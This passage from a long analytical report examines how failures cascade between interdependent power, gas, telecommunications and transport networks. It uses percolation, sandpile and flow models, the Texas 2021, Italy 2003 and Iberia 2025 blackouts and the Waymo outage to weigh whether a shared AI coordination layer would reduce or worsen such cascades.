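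A layer with data from both systems could have predicted this, but it is easy to exaggerate how much that would have helped. FERC and NERC attribute 23.5 percent of the fall in gas production to lost power in one passage and 21.5 percent in another, and FERC's summary uses the lower figure. Both figures include power lost to the weather as well as to the cuts, and nobody knows how to separate the two. On the reporting day that began at 9 a.m. on February 14, most of which came before the cuts, lost power already accounted for 18.1 percent of the fall. On February 17, the worst day for gas, it accounted for 21.6 percent.

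Problems with gas supply caused 27.3 percent of the generator outages across Texas and the neighboring regions. If outages rose in proportion to lost gas, lost power at gas sites explains at most about 6 percent of the outages (0.273 × 0.235), and the deliberate cuts explain less. The estimate is crude because a little extra gas might have kept some large stations running. But 60 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had them before any cuts began.

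The grid came closest to collapse too early for the loop to matter much. ERCOT ordered its first power cut at 1:20 a.m. on February 15. Before 2 a.m., the grid's frequency had fallen so far that operators had nine minutes to prevent another 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the entire grid.

Most of the damage came from frozen equipment, and coordination during the storm could not have insulated power stations. Freezing directly caused 44.2 percent of the generator outages. The storm was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had threatened the region's grids. Over 40 percent of the generator owners questioned in the areas where freezing was the main cause had not adopted specific recommendations from earlier events.

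Also, once no more supply can be brought in, coordination can only divide up the shortage. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. A better-informed controller might have spared the pumps, but some other customers would have lost power instead.

Even the part that coordination could have prevented did not require AI to prevent. During the storm, two transmission operators in the neighboring Southwest Power Pool (SPP) contacted gas companies and either left the gas sites connected or checked that the sites had their own generators. That June, Texas passed a law that set up a committee to map the electricity supply chain and required regulators to designate critical gas sites. Only sites that have prepared for severe weather can qualify, which makes sense because supplying electricity does not help if the well is frozen.

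A shared layer could improve on a list by using live readings. For example, it might detect that one gas plant had frozen and send its electricity to another that was still running. That would be valuable in a long emergency, particularly because every protected site leaves fewer circuits to share the cuts. Some Texans went without power for as long as four days. Still, the layer would improve much less on an accurate list and a telephone than on what Texas had.

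### Sharing data without sharing control

Britain is developing a way to find such links before a disaster. Connected Places Catapult's *Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo)* describes a digital twin (a computer model of real equipment) that covers energy, water and telecommunications. The twin combines weather data with models of each network to show how failures could spread between them, and it restricts who can see sensitive data. The first partners included Anglian Water, the telecommunications company BT and the electricity distributor UK Power Networks.

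The main advantage is that an owner can count benefits to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood wall around a substation costs £1 million and would save the electricity company £600,000 in expected losses, and the water and telephone companies £300,000 each. The electricity company wouldn't build it alone, although the total saving is £1.2 million. In the project's second phase, the consultancy Frontier Economics used real data from the three partners to compare strategies from the viewpoint of a single operator and of the whole system.

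Connected Places Catapult's *Unlocking climate resilience through connected Digital Twins* forecasts £4.4 billion in benefits from the project by 2080, or around £80 million a year if spread evenly. This is the project's own forecast, and it includes smarter investment as well as reduced disruption, so it can't be read as an estimate of cascades prevented. Work continues on an expanded version, CReDo+. According to the Energy Networks Association, it will cover electricity and gas networks and add experts' unwritten knowledge to the risk models.

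CReDo is a planning tool, so it can't reroute power or fuel during a storm. But depots and substations keep running when the model goes offline, and a mistake in it has to pass through several companies' investment decisions before it does any damage. A shared model like this would be a sensible first purchase for a region whose main problem is that nobody knows which sites depend on each other.

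### When a command can stop a cascade

Coordination needs spare capacity somewhere and a way to deliver it. Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. SPP and the southern part of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers states to the east, together had about as much generation out of service as Texas. But the eastern United States had milder weather, and MISO could import nearly 13,000 megawatts. The peak cuts in these two regions added up to 3,418 megawatts, compared with 20,000 in Texas. The regions differ in other ways, but the imports must explain a good part of the gap.

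Imports were also limited. On February 16, MISO asked its neighbors to let it send 3,700 megawatts south instead of 3,000. The neighbors refused because the extra flow would have forced them to curtail other deliveries, and MISO cut off 700 megawatts of demand.

Capacity also has to last as long as the shortage. The coordination layer in the example region can ask a refrigerated depot to reduce its power use for an hour, and the pumping station can rely on its tank for a day. Either would help with an evening peak, but the Texas cuts lasted almost 71 hours, and a depot that skips an hour of cooling will soon need that electricity anyway.

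Commands also have to arrive before the next failure:

| Event | Time available | What could act in time |
|---|---|---|
| A line carries three times its limit, by the relay formula that Huang, Cardenas and Baldick used | About 0.9 seconds | Local relays |
| The fast phase of the 2003 blackout | Less than 5 minutes in total | Local relays, or a remote controller that is already prepared |
| Falling frequency in Texas | 9 minutes | Control room staff, as happened |
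| Gas shortages reaching power stations | Often delayed by gas stored in pipelines | Staff with a telephone and a good list |

A center that acts once a minute, like the one in the Polish simulations, would miss the first event and have at most four or five chances to act in the second. An AI layer could decide faster, but readings would still take time to reach it, as would its orders to reach the switches. Speed is often not the obstacle between sectors, because fuel, water and goods move slowly. The Texas utilities, for example, had days to find out which gas sites they were about to disconnect.

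The remaining condition is that few failures find their way back. Suppose a grid is short of *D* megawatts, and every megawatt of demand it cuts causes the loss of another *g* megawatts of generation, because some of the cuts hit gas sites or communications. The operators then have to cut that amount too, which causes further losses, and the total is

D + gD + g²D + … = D/(1 − g)

With a shortage of 10,000 megawatts, the total cut is about 11,100 megawatts if *g* is 0.1 and 20,000 if *g* is 0.5. If *g* reaches 1, cutting demand never closes the gap. The value of *g* for Texas is unknown and would have changed from hour to hour, but the two-stage policy and the Texas law both lower it by protecting the customers that the grid depends on.

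A shared layer can lower *g* if it has data on which sites to spare, but can raise it if its own data center or relay nodes are among the customers that lose power. An assessor can estimate the net effect by replaying past emergencies on a model of the region with its existing control rooms, then with a good list of critical sites added, and then with the layer as well. Only the difference between the last two runs is due to the layer. The benefit is likely to be largest in emergencies that develop over minutes, which leave enough time for a remote command but not for a telephone call to another company.

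## Choosing how tightly to couple the infrastructures

A region that would gain from coordination still has to decide how much of it to have. The layer could help run a tenth of the substations and depots or all of them, and it could move a little load between infrastructures or a lot. The cascade models give three different answers about which is safest:

| Model | What a link between networks does | Safest coupling |
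|---|---|---|
| Percolation, with dependency links | Spreads failures | None |
| Load sharing | Carries excess load away, and sometimes brings it in | Some |
| Flow, with a control center and local fallback (Korkali and colleagues) | Carries readings and commands | Full |

The answers differ because they concern different kinds of link. A depot connected to a shared layer could have all three kinds of link at once. It might stop working if it loses its schedule, take deliveries that another depot can't handle, and cut its power draw on command. An assessor therefore needs a separate answer for each kind.

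Some links between networks make the whole system stronger, even in percolation models. Dong, Tian and colleagues found this in *Robustness of Network of Networks with Interdependent and Interconnected links* (2013) when they added connectivity links between networks. A node that loses its route inside its own network may still have one through the other. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) shows that when connectivity and dependency links are both present, the giant component can drop suddenly at one point and then shrink gradually to zero.

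### From sudden to gradual collapse

A region that can't eliminate dependency links still gains a lot by having fewer. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) modeled pairs of networks in which some nodes could run without a partner. The networks collapsed suddenly when the fraction of coupled nodes was high, as fully coupled networks do, but shrank gradually when it was low. Failures still passed back and forth between the networks, but they did less damage each time because fewer nodes had partners to bring down.

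The calculation is simplest when the same shock hits two similar networks, a case that Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, work through. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the shock in each network and *q* the coupling fraction. A node remains if it survives the shock and either has no partner or has one that is still working:

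x = p[(1 − q) + qpg]

Here *x* is the share of nodes that remain, and *g* is the chance that a remaining node belongs to the giant component. The share still working is *xg*. For random networks with *k* links per node, g = 1 − exp(−kxg). With five links per node, these equations give:

| Coupling fraction | Loss in both networks that causes collapse | Still working just before collapse |
|---|---|---|
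| 0 | 80% | Close to 0% |
| 25% | 73% | Close to 0% |
| 50% | 60% | Close to 0% |
| 60% | 51% | 5% |
| 75% | 41% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% | 25% |

The bottom row is the fully coupled case, in which losing 30 percent of both networks does the same damage as losing 51 percent of one. Halving the coupling doubles the loss that the networks can absorb. The switch from gradual to sudden collapse comes at

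q = 1 − [√(2k + 1) − 1]/k

which is about 54 percent for five links per node. Below that level, operators would at least see the networks shrinking before they disappeared.

The switch to abrupt collapse comes earlier if one network depends completely on the other. Suppose every substation needs its own node in the layer, and a shock hits the layer. By the formula of Parshani and colleagues, the collapse is gradual only if fewer than about 21 percent of the layer's nodes need the grid in return. In such a design, giving enough of the layer's nodes backup power would keep them running and also make the grid fail gradually instead of abruptly.

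This reassurance is weaker for networks shaped by geography. Bashan and colleagues repeated the analysis for square lattices, in which every node links only to its four nearest neighbors, and found that any amount of coupling makes the collapse sudden. At a coupling fraction of 50 percent, two lattices collapse while about half of their nodes still work, whereas random networks with the same average number of links shrink gradually to nothing. A lattice near its threshold breaks up so quickly as nodes fail that even a little damage returning from the other lattice can make it collapse. Bashan and colleagues expect power grids to behave like lattices because their lines have a typical length. Real grids also have some long lines, so they probably fall between lattices and random networks.

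The distance between partners also matters. *Robustness of a Network Formed of Spatially Embedded Networks* (Shekhtman, Berezin and colleagues, 2014) finds that two fully coupled lattices collapse suddenly only if partners can be more than about eight grid steps apart. When partners are close, both networks tend to fail in the same places, so less of the damage is new. With 11 coupled lattices, however, partners one step apart are enough for a sudden collapse. A layer that ties a depot to a data center 300 miles away creates this more dangerous long-distance dependence.

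### Surviving the loss of the layer

A shared layer connects the networks in a star, with the layer at the center. The arrangement of the networks doesn't matter when they are fully coupled, but Gao and colleagues found that it affects what survives in a partially coupled star. Dong and colleagues simulated partially coupled stars with 100,000 nodes per network and damaged the center. The collapse was gradual at a coupling fraction of 0.1 and sudden at 0.8. The center also became weaker as they added outer networks, because it depended on all of them.

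For a layer that runs in a few data centers, the most important case is the loss of the whole center at once. In the equations of Dong and colleagues, each outer network then loses exactly the nodes that depended on the center. If the outer networks have five links per node and no other links between them, the result is:

| Share of each infrastructure that stops without the layer | Still working after the layer is lost |
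|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% or more | 0% |

This table is one of the more useful percolation results for an AI layer because it doesn't rely on the unrealistic assumption of one layer node per site. However, it assumes that the dependent sites are scattered at random. It is also too optimistic for infrastructures laid out like lattices, which would break into disconnected pieces once about 41 percent of their sites stopped.

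The bigger problem is that power, freight and payments already depend on each other. Suppose they do so completely, in the one-to-one groups described earlier (substation 17, depot 17 and bank 17). If the sites that depend on the layer are chosen at random and separately in each infrastructure, losing the layer destroys all three once only 15 percent of each depends on it. The failed sites mostly fall in different groups, so about 61 percent of groups (0.85³) remain intact, just below the 62 percent that three coupled networks need to survive. If the layer takes on whole groups instead, the limit rises to 38 percent. A region that wants to start small might therefore do better to connect everything in one district than a few sites of each kind everywhere.

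Partial coupling has a hard upper limit when all four networks depend on each other in loops. The formulas in the 2013 paper by Gao and colleagues put this limit at about 47 percent for networks with five links per node. If each network depends on each of the other three for more than that share of its nodes, the failure of a single node destroys all four networks. The collapse is sudden when the share is between about 35 and 47 percent, and gradual when it is lower.

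Bashan and colleagues also found that in stars made of lattices, the outer networks collapsed together with the center when there were few of them, but survived its collapse when there were many. A center that depends on many networks fails early, while the damage elsewhere is still light enough for the outer networks to keep working without it. This shows that outer networks can outlive the center if enough of their nodes don't depend on it, though it is hardly an argument for making the coordination layer fragile.

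### Links that carry load

The best-known case for coupling infrastructures a little comes from the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues. In the model, load arrives one unit at a time at random nodes. When a node holds as many units as it has links, it sends one unit along each link. Each unit sent has a 1 percent chance of disappearing, so the load can't build up forever.

The main simulations used two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network, and some also had one link to the other network. Brummitt and colleagues counted a cascade as large if it overloaded more than 1,000 nodes in a given network. As the share of nodes with an outside link rose from 0.1 percent to 7.5 percent (give or take 1 point), large cascades in each network became about 70 percent less frequent. Above that share, they became more frequent again.

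Two trends produce this minimum as links are added. Large cascades that start inside a network become about 80 percent less common at first, because some of the load moves to the neighbor, which can usually absorb it. Meanwhile, large cascades that arrive from the neighbor become steadily more common. With too many links, the exported load also flows back.

The 7.5 percent figure depends too much on the model's settings to serve as a design target. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 1,000 nodes per network and faster loss of load, the minimum was about 12 percent. The sandpile model also leaves out generators and customers. The existence of a minimum is more dependable than its exact location, since Brummitt and colleagues also found one with other network sizes and numbers of links. The largest cascades also shrank when they added a few links between maps of two real grids in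 the southeastern United States.

Whether large cascades become more frequent at high coupling depends on how the networks are wired. Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019), in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks*, ran sandpile models on pairs of 5,000-node networks that each had a few very well-connected hubs. In one design, nodes mostly linked to others in their own network with a similar number of links. Adding random links between two such networks eventually made large cascades more frequent, as in the earlier study. When the links between the networks joined hubs to hubs, the risk to each network fell, then stayed roughly flat once more than about 20 percent of nodes had such links. When the links within each network were random, the risk also leveled off, whichever nodes the links between the networks joined. Some infrastructures might therefore tolerate a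 lot of load sharing, but an assessor would need a map of their actual connections to know.

How tightly an operator should couple also depends on the size of failure it most wants to avoid. In the sandpile simulations by Brummitt and colleagues, small cascades of up to 51 nodes became more common with every added link between networks. A company whose regulator counts outages regardless of size would prefer isolation, even though isolation makes its worst outages more likely.

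### Safer networks and larger joint failures

Linking the networks can benefit both without benefiting the region as a whole, because the links move overloads between the networks without reducing the total. In the approximate theory behind the sandpile results, each overloaded node causes one further overload on average, however many links join the networks. With 7.5 percent of nodes linked, that average consists of about 0.98 overloads in the same network and 0.02 in the other.

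The largest cascades across both networks grow as links between them are added. Brummitt and colleagues traced most of this growth to capacity. In the model, a node with more links can hold more load. Each new link therefore lets the system carry more load, which a cascade can then release. To test this explanation, they replaced some links within each network with links between the networks, leaving total capacity unchanged. The largest joint cascades did not grow significantly. Companies usually add new lines and keep the old ones, often because demand is rising, so the case in which cascades grow is more realistic.

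*Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010), a companion study, reports that sparse links between networks stabilize them individually but destabilize them jointly. It recommends adding links to prevent large cascades in one network, and removing links to prevent cascades that are large in both. Whether a cascade is large in both networks is a different measure from its total size, because two cascades can overload the same number of nodes, one within a single network and the other split between both. The split cascade may be much worse for the public, since a failed railway can't bring fuel to a failed grid.

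*Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (Scala, De Sanctis Lucentini and colleagues, 2015) finds the same trade-off with a different rule for moving load. It models two networks carrying goods that can replace each other, such as gas and electricity for heating. When lines fail, part of their load moves to the other network and the rest spreads equally over the lines that remain. Stronger coupling widens both the range of loads at which both networks are safe and the range at which both fail, and it narrows the range at which only one fails.

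A worked example shows how the same link can save one pair of networks and destroy another. Suppose line capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 40 megawatts, so that a network on its own can bear an average load of up to 10 megawatts per line. When coupled, each network passes half the load of its failed lines to the other. The equations of Scala and colleagues then give:

| Average load per line | Without coupling | With coupling |
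|---|---|---|
| A: 11 MW, B: 4 MW | A collapses; B loses 11% of its lines | Both survive; A loses 37% of its lines and B loses 17% |
| A: 11 MW, B: 9 MW | A collapses; B loses 34% of its lines | Both collapse |

In the upper row, coupling saves A and leaves B modestly worse off. In the lower row, B has too little spare capacity to help, and it fails too. If the two networks have equal loads, coupling does not change the load at which they break, because neither has more spare capacity than the other.

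### Why operators want different amounts of coupling

Brummitt and colleagues also joined two networks of unequal capacity, a weaker one with three inside links per node and a stronger one with four. Cascades from the stronger network to the weaker one were about 25 percent larger on average than those going the other way. Large cascades were rarest in the weaker network when about 5 percent of nodes had outside links, and in the stronger network when about 30 percent did.

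At any level between 5 and 30 percent, the weaker operator would want fewer links and the stronger would want more. If both must agree to each new link, they will probably stop near 5 percent, and the stronger operator will miss most of the benefit of coupling. If the stronger operator can insist on more links, the weaker one will have more large cascades than it would choose. The stronger operator might settle the dispute by paying the weaker one, although the model doesn't include payments.

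The same conflict arises between the two real grids, which have 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. The larger grid carries more load per node, so in the model it would benefit from more links and its neighbor from fewer. An operator also has to consider how often cascades start in the neighboring grid. With 16 links, the largest cascades arriving from the smaller grid would match the larger grid's own if new load reached each of the smaller grid's nodes about 15 times as often as it reached each of the larger grid's. Some neighboring grids in that part of the country differ by more than this.

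Brummitt and colleagues suggest that such imbalances could lead to an arms race, in which each operator builds capacity to protect itself from its neighbors. If the extra capacity fills up with load, the largest joint cascades could grow again. Even an agreement that satisfies both operators can leave the public worse off, because each operator tries to prevent large failures in its own network and neither is responsible for failures that span both.

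### What the results suggest for a shared layer

None of these studies includes an AI layer, so applying them to one is an inference. The sandpile and flow results apply only where one system can take over work from another, as with neighboring grids but not a bank and a railway. Unlike a fixed link, an AI layer can also change how much it transfers from minute to minute.

When choosing the *number of sites*, the most useful distinction is between connecting a site to the layer and making it depend on the layer. The percolation results limit how many sites may stop when the layer does. They don't rule out sending readings from every site, if the sites have working local fallback. A region could connect all its depots and still keep the share that would stop below 10 percent. Every connected site would still need limits on commands.

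If some sites must depend on the layer, they should probably not be the best-connected ones. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011), in *Networks formed from interdependent networks*, cite work showing that two networks are more robust when their best-connected nodes can run without the other network. This is a problem for the layer's designers, because coordination would be most valuable at a site like a major rail junction. The region could still connect the junction, but it should first pay for a fallback that lets the junction run without the layer.

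The best *functions* to approve are those that move load to where there is room for it, such as shifting a depot's electricity use away from the evening peak. The rewiring test suggests attaching a condition to approval, because if the layer's better scheduling lets each company run its equipment closer to the limit, the region gets the extra load that made joint cascades larger. The assessor could ask each operator to keep a stated amount of spare capacity and check a year later whether it is still there.

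*Advice* doesn't closely match any of the models. It creates little dependence as long as staff can still do the work themselves, and it lets them stop a transfer that would overload their own network. It is slower than direct control, so direct control makes more sense for transfers that must happen within minutes, but not for fuel bookings that take effect the next day.

*Authority in an emergency* is the hardest choice, because the right decision in the example of networks A and B depends on B's load. Always sharing load destroys B in the lower row, and never sharing it loses A in the upper row. A layer that read both loads could share in the upper row and refuse in the lower, which would be better than any fixed level of coupling. No study cited here tests whether an AI system would make this decision correctly while lines were failing and readings were missing.

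B's operator should therefore keep the right to refuse load, and B's own equipment should enforce it. But if every operator refuses at the first sign of trouble, the coupling adds risk on ordinary days without helping on bad ones. Neighbors may also have good reasons to refuse, as MISO's neighbors did in February 2021. The operators could agree in advance how much load each must accept while its own load is below a set level. In the example, B would have to help at 4 megawatts per line and could refuse at 9.

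## Checking the predictions against real failures and experiments

More simulations can't determine how much coupling is safe, because each is built on its own assumption about how failures spread. Comparing a specific prediction with real blackouts can help.

### Italy, September 2003

In the network literature, Italy's blackout of September 28, 2003, is the standard example of a cascade that passes back and forth between two networks. Parandehgheibi and Modiano repeat the usual account, from Vittorio Rosato and co-workers, that failures in the power grid cut electricity to some communication switches, and substations that had lost their control then failed too. If this account is right, the blackout is direct evidence for the percolation models.

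The official investigators found a different sequence. This timeline comes from UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), which the association of continental Europe's grid operators published:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | A heavily loaded Swiss line arcs to a tree and disconnects |
| 03:11 | The Swiss coordination center phones Rome and asks Italy to import 300 megawatts less |
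| 03:21 | Italy has complied, but a second Swiss line is still overloaded |
| 03:25 | The second line arcs to a tree; about 12 seconds later Italy has lost its links to the rest of the European grid |
| 03:28 | The Italian grid collapses |
| 06:31 | Rome's control room loses sight of the Florence area and the area north of Rome |
| 08:50 | It also loses sight of the Naples and Palermo areas |
| 13:17 | It can see all these areas again |
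| 21:40 | Sicily has power again, and the emergency ends |

The first communication outage for which UCTE gives a time began three hours after the collapse. UCTE names four main reasons for the blackout, none of which involves a telecommunications failure: operators could not reconnect the first line, they responded too weakly to the overload on the second, the Italian grid became unstable as it separated, and trees stood too close to the lines.

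Electrical effects are enough to explain the collapse. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity, so the separation left it short of about 6,650 megawatts. Automatic relays switched off pumps, factories and neighborhoods, about 10,900 megawatts in all. That would have been plenty, but low frequency and unstable voltage also made generators disconnect to protect themselves, which removed another 7,500 megawatts. The surviving generators raised their output and demand sagged a little, which together contributed 1,400 megawatts. The remaining gap was about

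14,200 − 10,900 − 1,400 = 1,900 MW

and the frequency kept falling until the last generators disconnected. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, likewise describes load shedding that could not restore the balance.

The dependence did run both ways, but the effect of telecommunications failures on the grid is documented only for the recovery. UCTE thought that the telecommunications outage at 06:31 had little effect on the restoration time. Later outages in Naples and Palermo did complicate the work, and in the south operators had so much trouble switching substations remotely that they sent crews to do it by hand. UCTE's account of the restoration does not explain why the telecommunications network failed. One guess that fits the timing is that batteries ran down after three hours.

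According to Parandehgheibi and Modiano, Rosato's group also ran simulations using data from the Italian networks, and in those simulations grid failures led to communication failures. The percolation models need the reverse effect as well, with working substations failing because they have lost communication. UCTE's sequence of events for the collapse does not include such failures.

The Italian blackout is better evidence for the opposite hope, that a controller who could see several networks could stop a cascade. After the first line failed, operators had about 15 minutes before the second one overheated and sagged. Italy's pumped-storage plants were using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill, and UCTE considers stopping them the right response. Operators in Rome could also have cut off 1,200 megawatts of industrial demand within two minutes. The only operator on shift at the Swiss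 center did not know about the 15-minute limit and asked for a reduction of only 300 megawatts.

A program with both countries' readings and the correct limit could have requested more, and sooner, without using AI. Both networks were also parts of one electricity system, so we can learn little from the case about coordinating a grid with a railway.

Local fallback had a mixed record. In May 1993, most of Italy separated from its neighbors with a shortage of 4,100 megawatts, and automatic disconnection of pumps and customers stabilized the frequency. UCTE attributes the different outcome in 2003 mainly to the instability that came with the separation. In 2003, 31 thermal generating units tried to fall back to powering only their own equipment, which would have let them help restart the grid quickly. Eight succeeded, so assuming that every unit's fallback would work as designed would have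 been wrong for about three-quarters of them.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by an overvoltage cascade.

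The cascade depended on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Generators can absorb reactive power to hold the voltage down. When the voltage in southern Spain rose too high, protection devices disconnected some generators. Those generators stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

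The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada at 12:32:57. It lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

Most of the flow models described earlier could not have reproduced this cascade, because their linear equations treat voltage as constant. In the Italian case, they would have reproduced the line overloads but not the voltage collapse that followed. Testing a coordination layer only on a linear model would therefore miss the mechanism behind Europe's worst recent blackout.

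Emergency controls automatically disconnected customers in both countries, but they also failed to stop the overvoltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage, according to the panel's analysis. A coordination layer trained mostly on past shortages could easily make the same mistake.

An earlier intervention had a similar side effect. That morning, operators followed a protocol agreed between France and Spain to damp oscillations in the grid. This worked but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of their shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

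A remote AI system that acted once a minute would also have been too late, although the case seems to favor faster automation because spare capacity existed and only the commands were late. ENTSO-E recommends better voltage control at the generators, which fits the earlier finding that only local equipment can respond within seconds.

The event also supports the prediction that many sites with similar rules can disconnect together, as the data centers in Northern Virginia did. ENTSO-E found that many generators' protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed its main transmission lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators would disconnect.

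There was little formal warning. A blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), reproduces part of the panel's full report, which applies the official European scale for grid incidents. The voltage in Spain exceeded 110 percent of normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations violated none of its criteria.

The failures spread from Spain's grid. No generators disconnected in Portugal until 12:33:18. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports a very brief disruption in a small area of southwest France and no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. Losing the lines to France cut the peninsula off from help but also kept the collapse from spreading further.

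The blackout then cut internet and telephone connections, halted trains and closed businesses (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). This matches the incident records, in which cascades mostly run from energy to telecommunications. The telecommunications outages are very unlikely to have contributed to the collapse itself, because even a small backup battery lasts longer than 24 seconds. Communication may have mattered during the restoration, since ENTSO-E's recommendations on restarting the grid cover it.

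Batteries probably determined how long many telephone sites kept working, but ENTSO-E's briefing covers only the electricity system and has no figures on site batteries or card payments. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* reports that supply was restored after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A mobile site with two hours of battery, BCG's figure for remote areas, would have been out of service for most of that time unless its district was among the first to regain power.

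A Portuguese parliamentary working group has since proposed at least 72 hours of backup energy for hospitals and emergency services, and 24 hours for other critical infrastructure, according to Euronews' *'It felt like the world was ending'* (2026). Twenty-four hours of backup would have covered the outage in both countries.

### San Francisco, December 2025

The closest real event to the failure of a shared AI layer occurred when some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped during a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The power failure affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic signals. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

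The cars had a local fallback, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars handled easy crossings locally, but occasionally a car asked a shared service to confirm that its choice was safe. So many cars asked at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

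A simple queueing formula shows how suddenly such a service can fail. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per minute, and the support team can answer *c* per minute, the average time until a car has its answer is

W = 1/(c − a) minutes

This version treats the team as one very fast operator who can answer, say, 20 requests a minute. At 5 requests a minute, a car waits about 4 seconds, and at 15 it waits 12 seconds. At 19 it waits a minute. Above 20, the queue grows for as long as requests keep arriving that fast. If 30 a minute arrive for an hour, 600 cars are waiting at the end, and the last will wait half an hour. When requests drop back to 5 a minute, the team needs another 40 minutes to clear the queue.

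These figures are invented, and Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays. But its account fits the pattern, because Waymo said the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. A team sized for independent requests can have plenty of capacity until one event causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. In the example, halving the number of requests from 30 to 15 a minute would bring the wait back to 12 seconds. But the whole fleet will now act on the same outage information, so a false report could affect every car.

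The outage also shows the value of central control. When the city asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Drivers acting separately would have been much harder to clear from the roads.

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals. That is plausible, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so, and its account includes no estimate of how much congestion its own cars caused. The event also involved only one company's fleet, so it tests what happens when a shared hub is overloaded, not the coordination of several infrastructures.

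For a coordination layer, the lesson applies most directly to human review, because several of the safeguards in earlier sections require a person to check a large fuel order or payment. If a storm makes every depot and power station submit unusual orders within the same hour, the reviewers could become the bottleneck. An assessor should size the review team to handle that many orders at once.

### A laboratory test with superconductors

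None of these events tests the best-known mathematical result, that two networks which would each shrink gradually in isolation can collapse suddenly when they depend on each other. The best evidence for that result comes from a physics laboratory. In *Interdependent superconducting networks*, Bonamassa and co-authors (2023) built two networks from disordered superconductors and separated them with a thin insulating film.

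A superconductor carries current without resistance while it is cold enough. In a disordered one, different segments lose this property at slightly different temperatures. As a single network warms, it therefore changes gradually from superconducting to normal. The film kept current from passing between the two networks but let heat through, and the heat acted as the dependency link:

1. A segment in one network warms up and starts to resist the current.
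2. The resistance produces heat.
3. The heat crosses the film and warms the other network, where more segments lose their superconductivity.
4. Those segments produce heat of their own, some of which returns to the first network.

The heat from a segment is I²R, where *I* is the current and *R* the resistance, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. The researchers could therefore strengthen the dependence by raising the current. At high currents, both networks switched abruptly and together, as the theory of interdependent networks predicts.

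The sudden transition occurs in a real material, where a physical mechanism carries failures back and forth. This is good evidence that the transition is more than a product of idealized equations.

The experiment confirms what happens if the model's assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that a power grid and a freight network will behave the same way. Most of the doubts about infrastructure concern those assumptions. Heat crosses the film everywhere, in both directions and without anyone deciding to send it, which is about as close to full coupling as a physical system can get. The film has no equivalent of a depot with a fuel stockpile or an operator who reroutes a train.

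### Looking for AI in the record

No AI system caused or prevented the Italian or Iberian blackout, as far as the official accounts show. The August 2026 survey by Thapa and colleagues is the best place to look for cases where AI made a cascade between infrastructures better or worse. They reviewed the literature for answers to 50 questions, including when AI systems "amplify rather than dampen" the spread of failures and when protective AI makes cascades worse.

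The answers describe two mechanisms but include no observed case of either effect. In the first, an attacker corrupts a demand forecast, which leads to wrong instructions for power stations, and relays respond to the resulting stress until several systems fail. In the second, AI protection systems react to each other's actions and reinforce a disturbance that each was meant to suppress. Both mechanisms are believable, but neither comes with a measured frequency or size. The first resembles the active failures described earlier, and the second resembles herding.

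Evidence for damping is just as limited. Thapa and colleagues discuss AI that sorts alarms, summarizes incidents and investigates anomalies, which might help operators act sooner, but they don't show that it stopped a cascade. The case for damping still rests on simulations such as the one by Korkali and colleagues, in which the controller was not an AI system.

The survey probably missed some relevant cases. Its main search ended in January 2026, and it includes accidents only if they are connected to security, so the San Francisco backlog might not have qualified. Thapa and colleagues also warn that their counts measure how much researchers have written about a subject, not how often incidents occur. Successful damping is especially hard to find because a cascade that an AI system stops early may go unnoticed and never produce an incident report.

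They call for test environments with old equipment, realistic operator procedures and paths for failures to spread, so that researchers can measure whether failures stay contained. An operator could start more cheaply by logging near misses, including what the AI recommended, what staff did and what happened next.

### Results by prediction

The verdicts below apply to the events and experiments named in each row. Two rows draw on incidents from earlier sections.

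| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and communication failures feed each other until both networks collapse | Italy: the timed communication outages came hours after the grid collapsed | Contradicted as an explanation of Italy's blackout |
| Lost communications make a blackout harder to repair | Italy: remote switching failed and crews had to go to substations | Supported |
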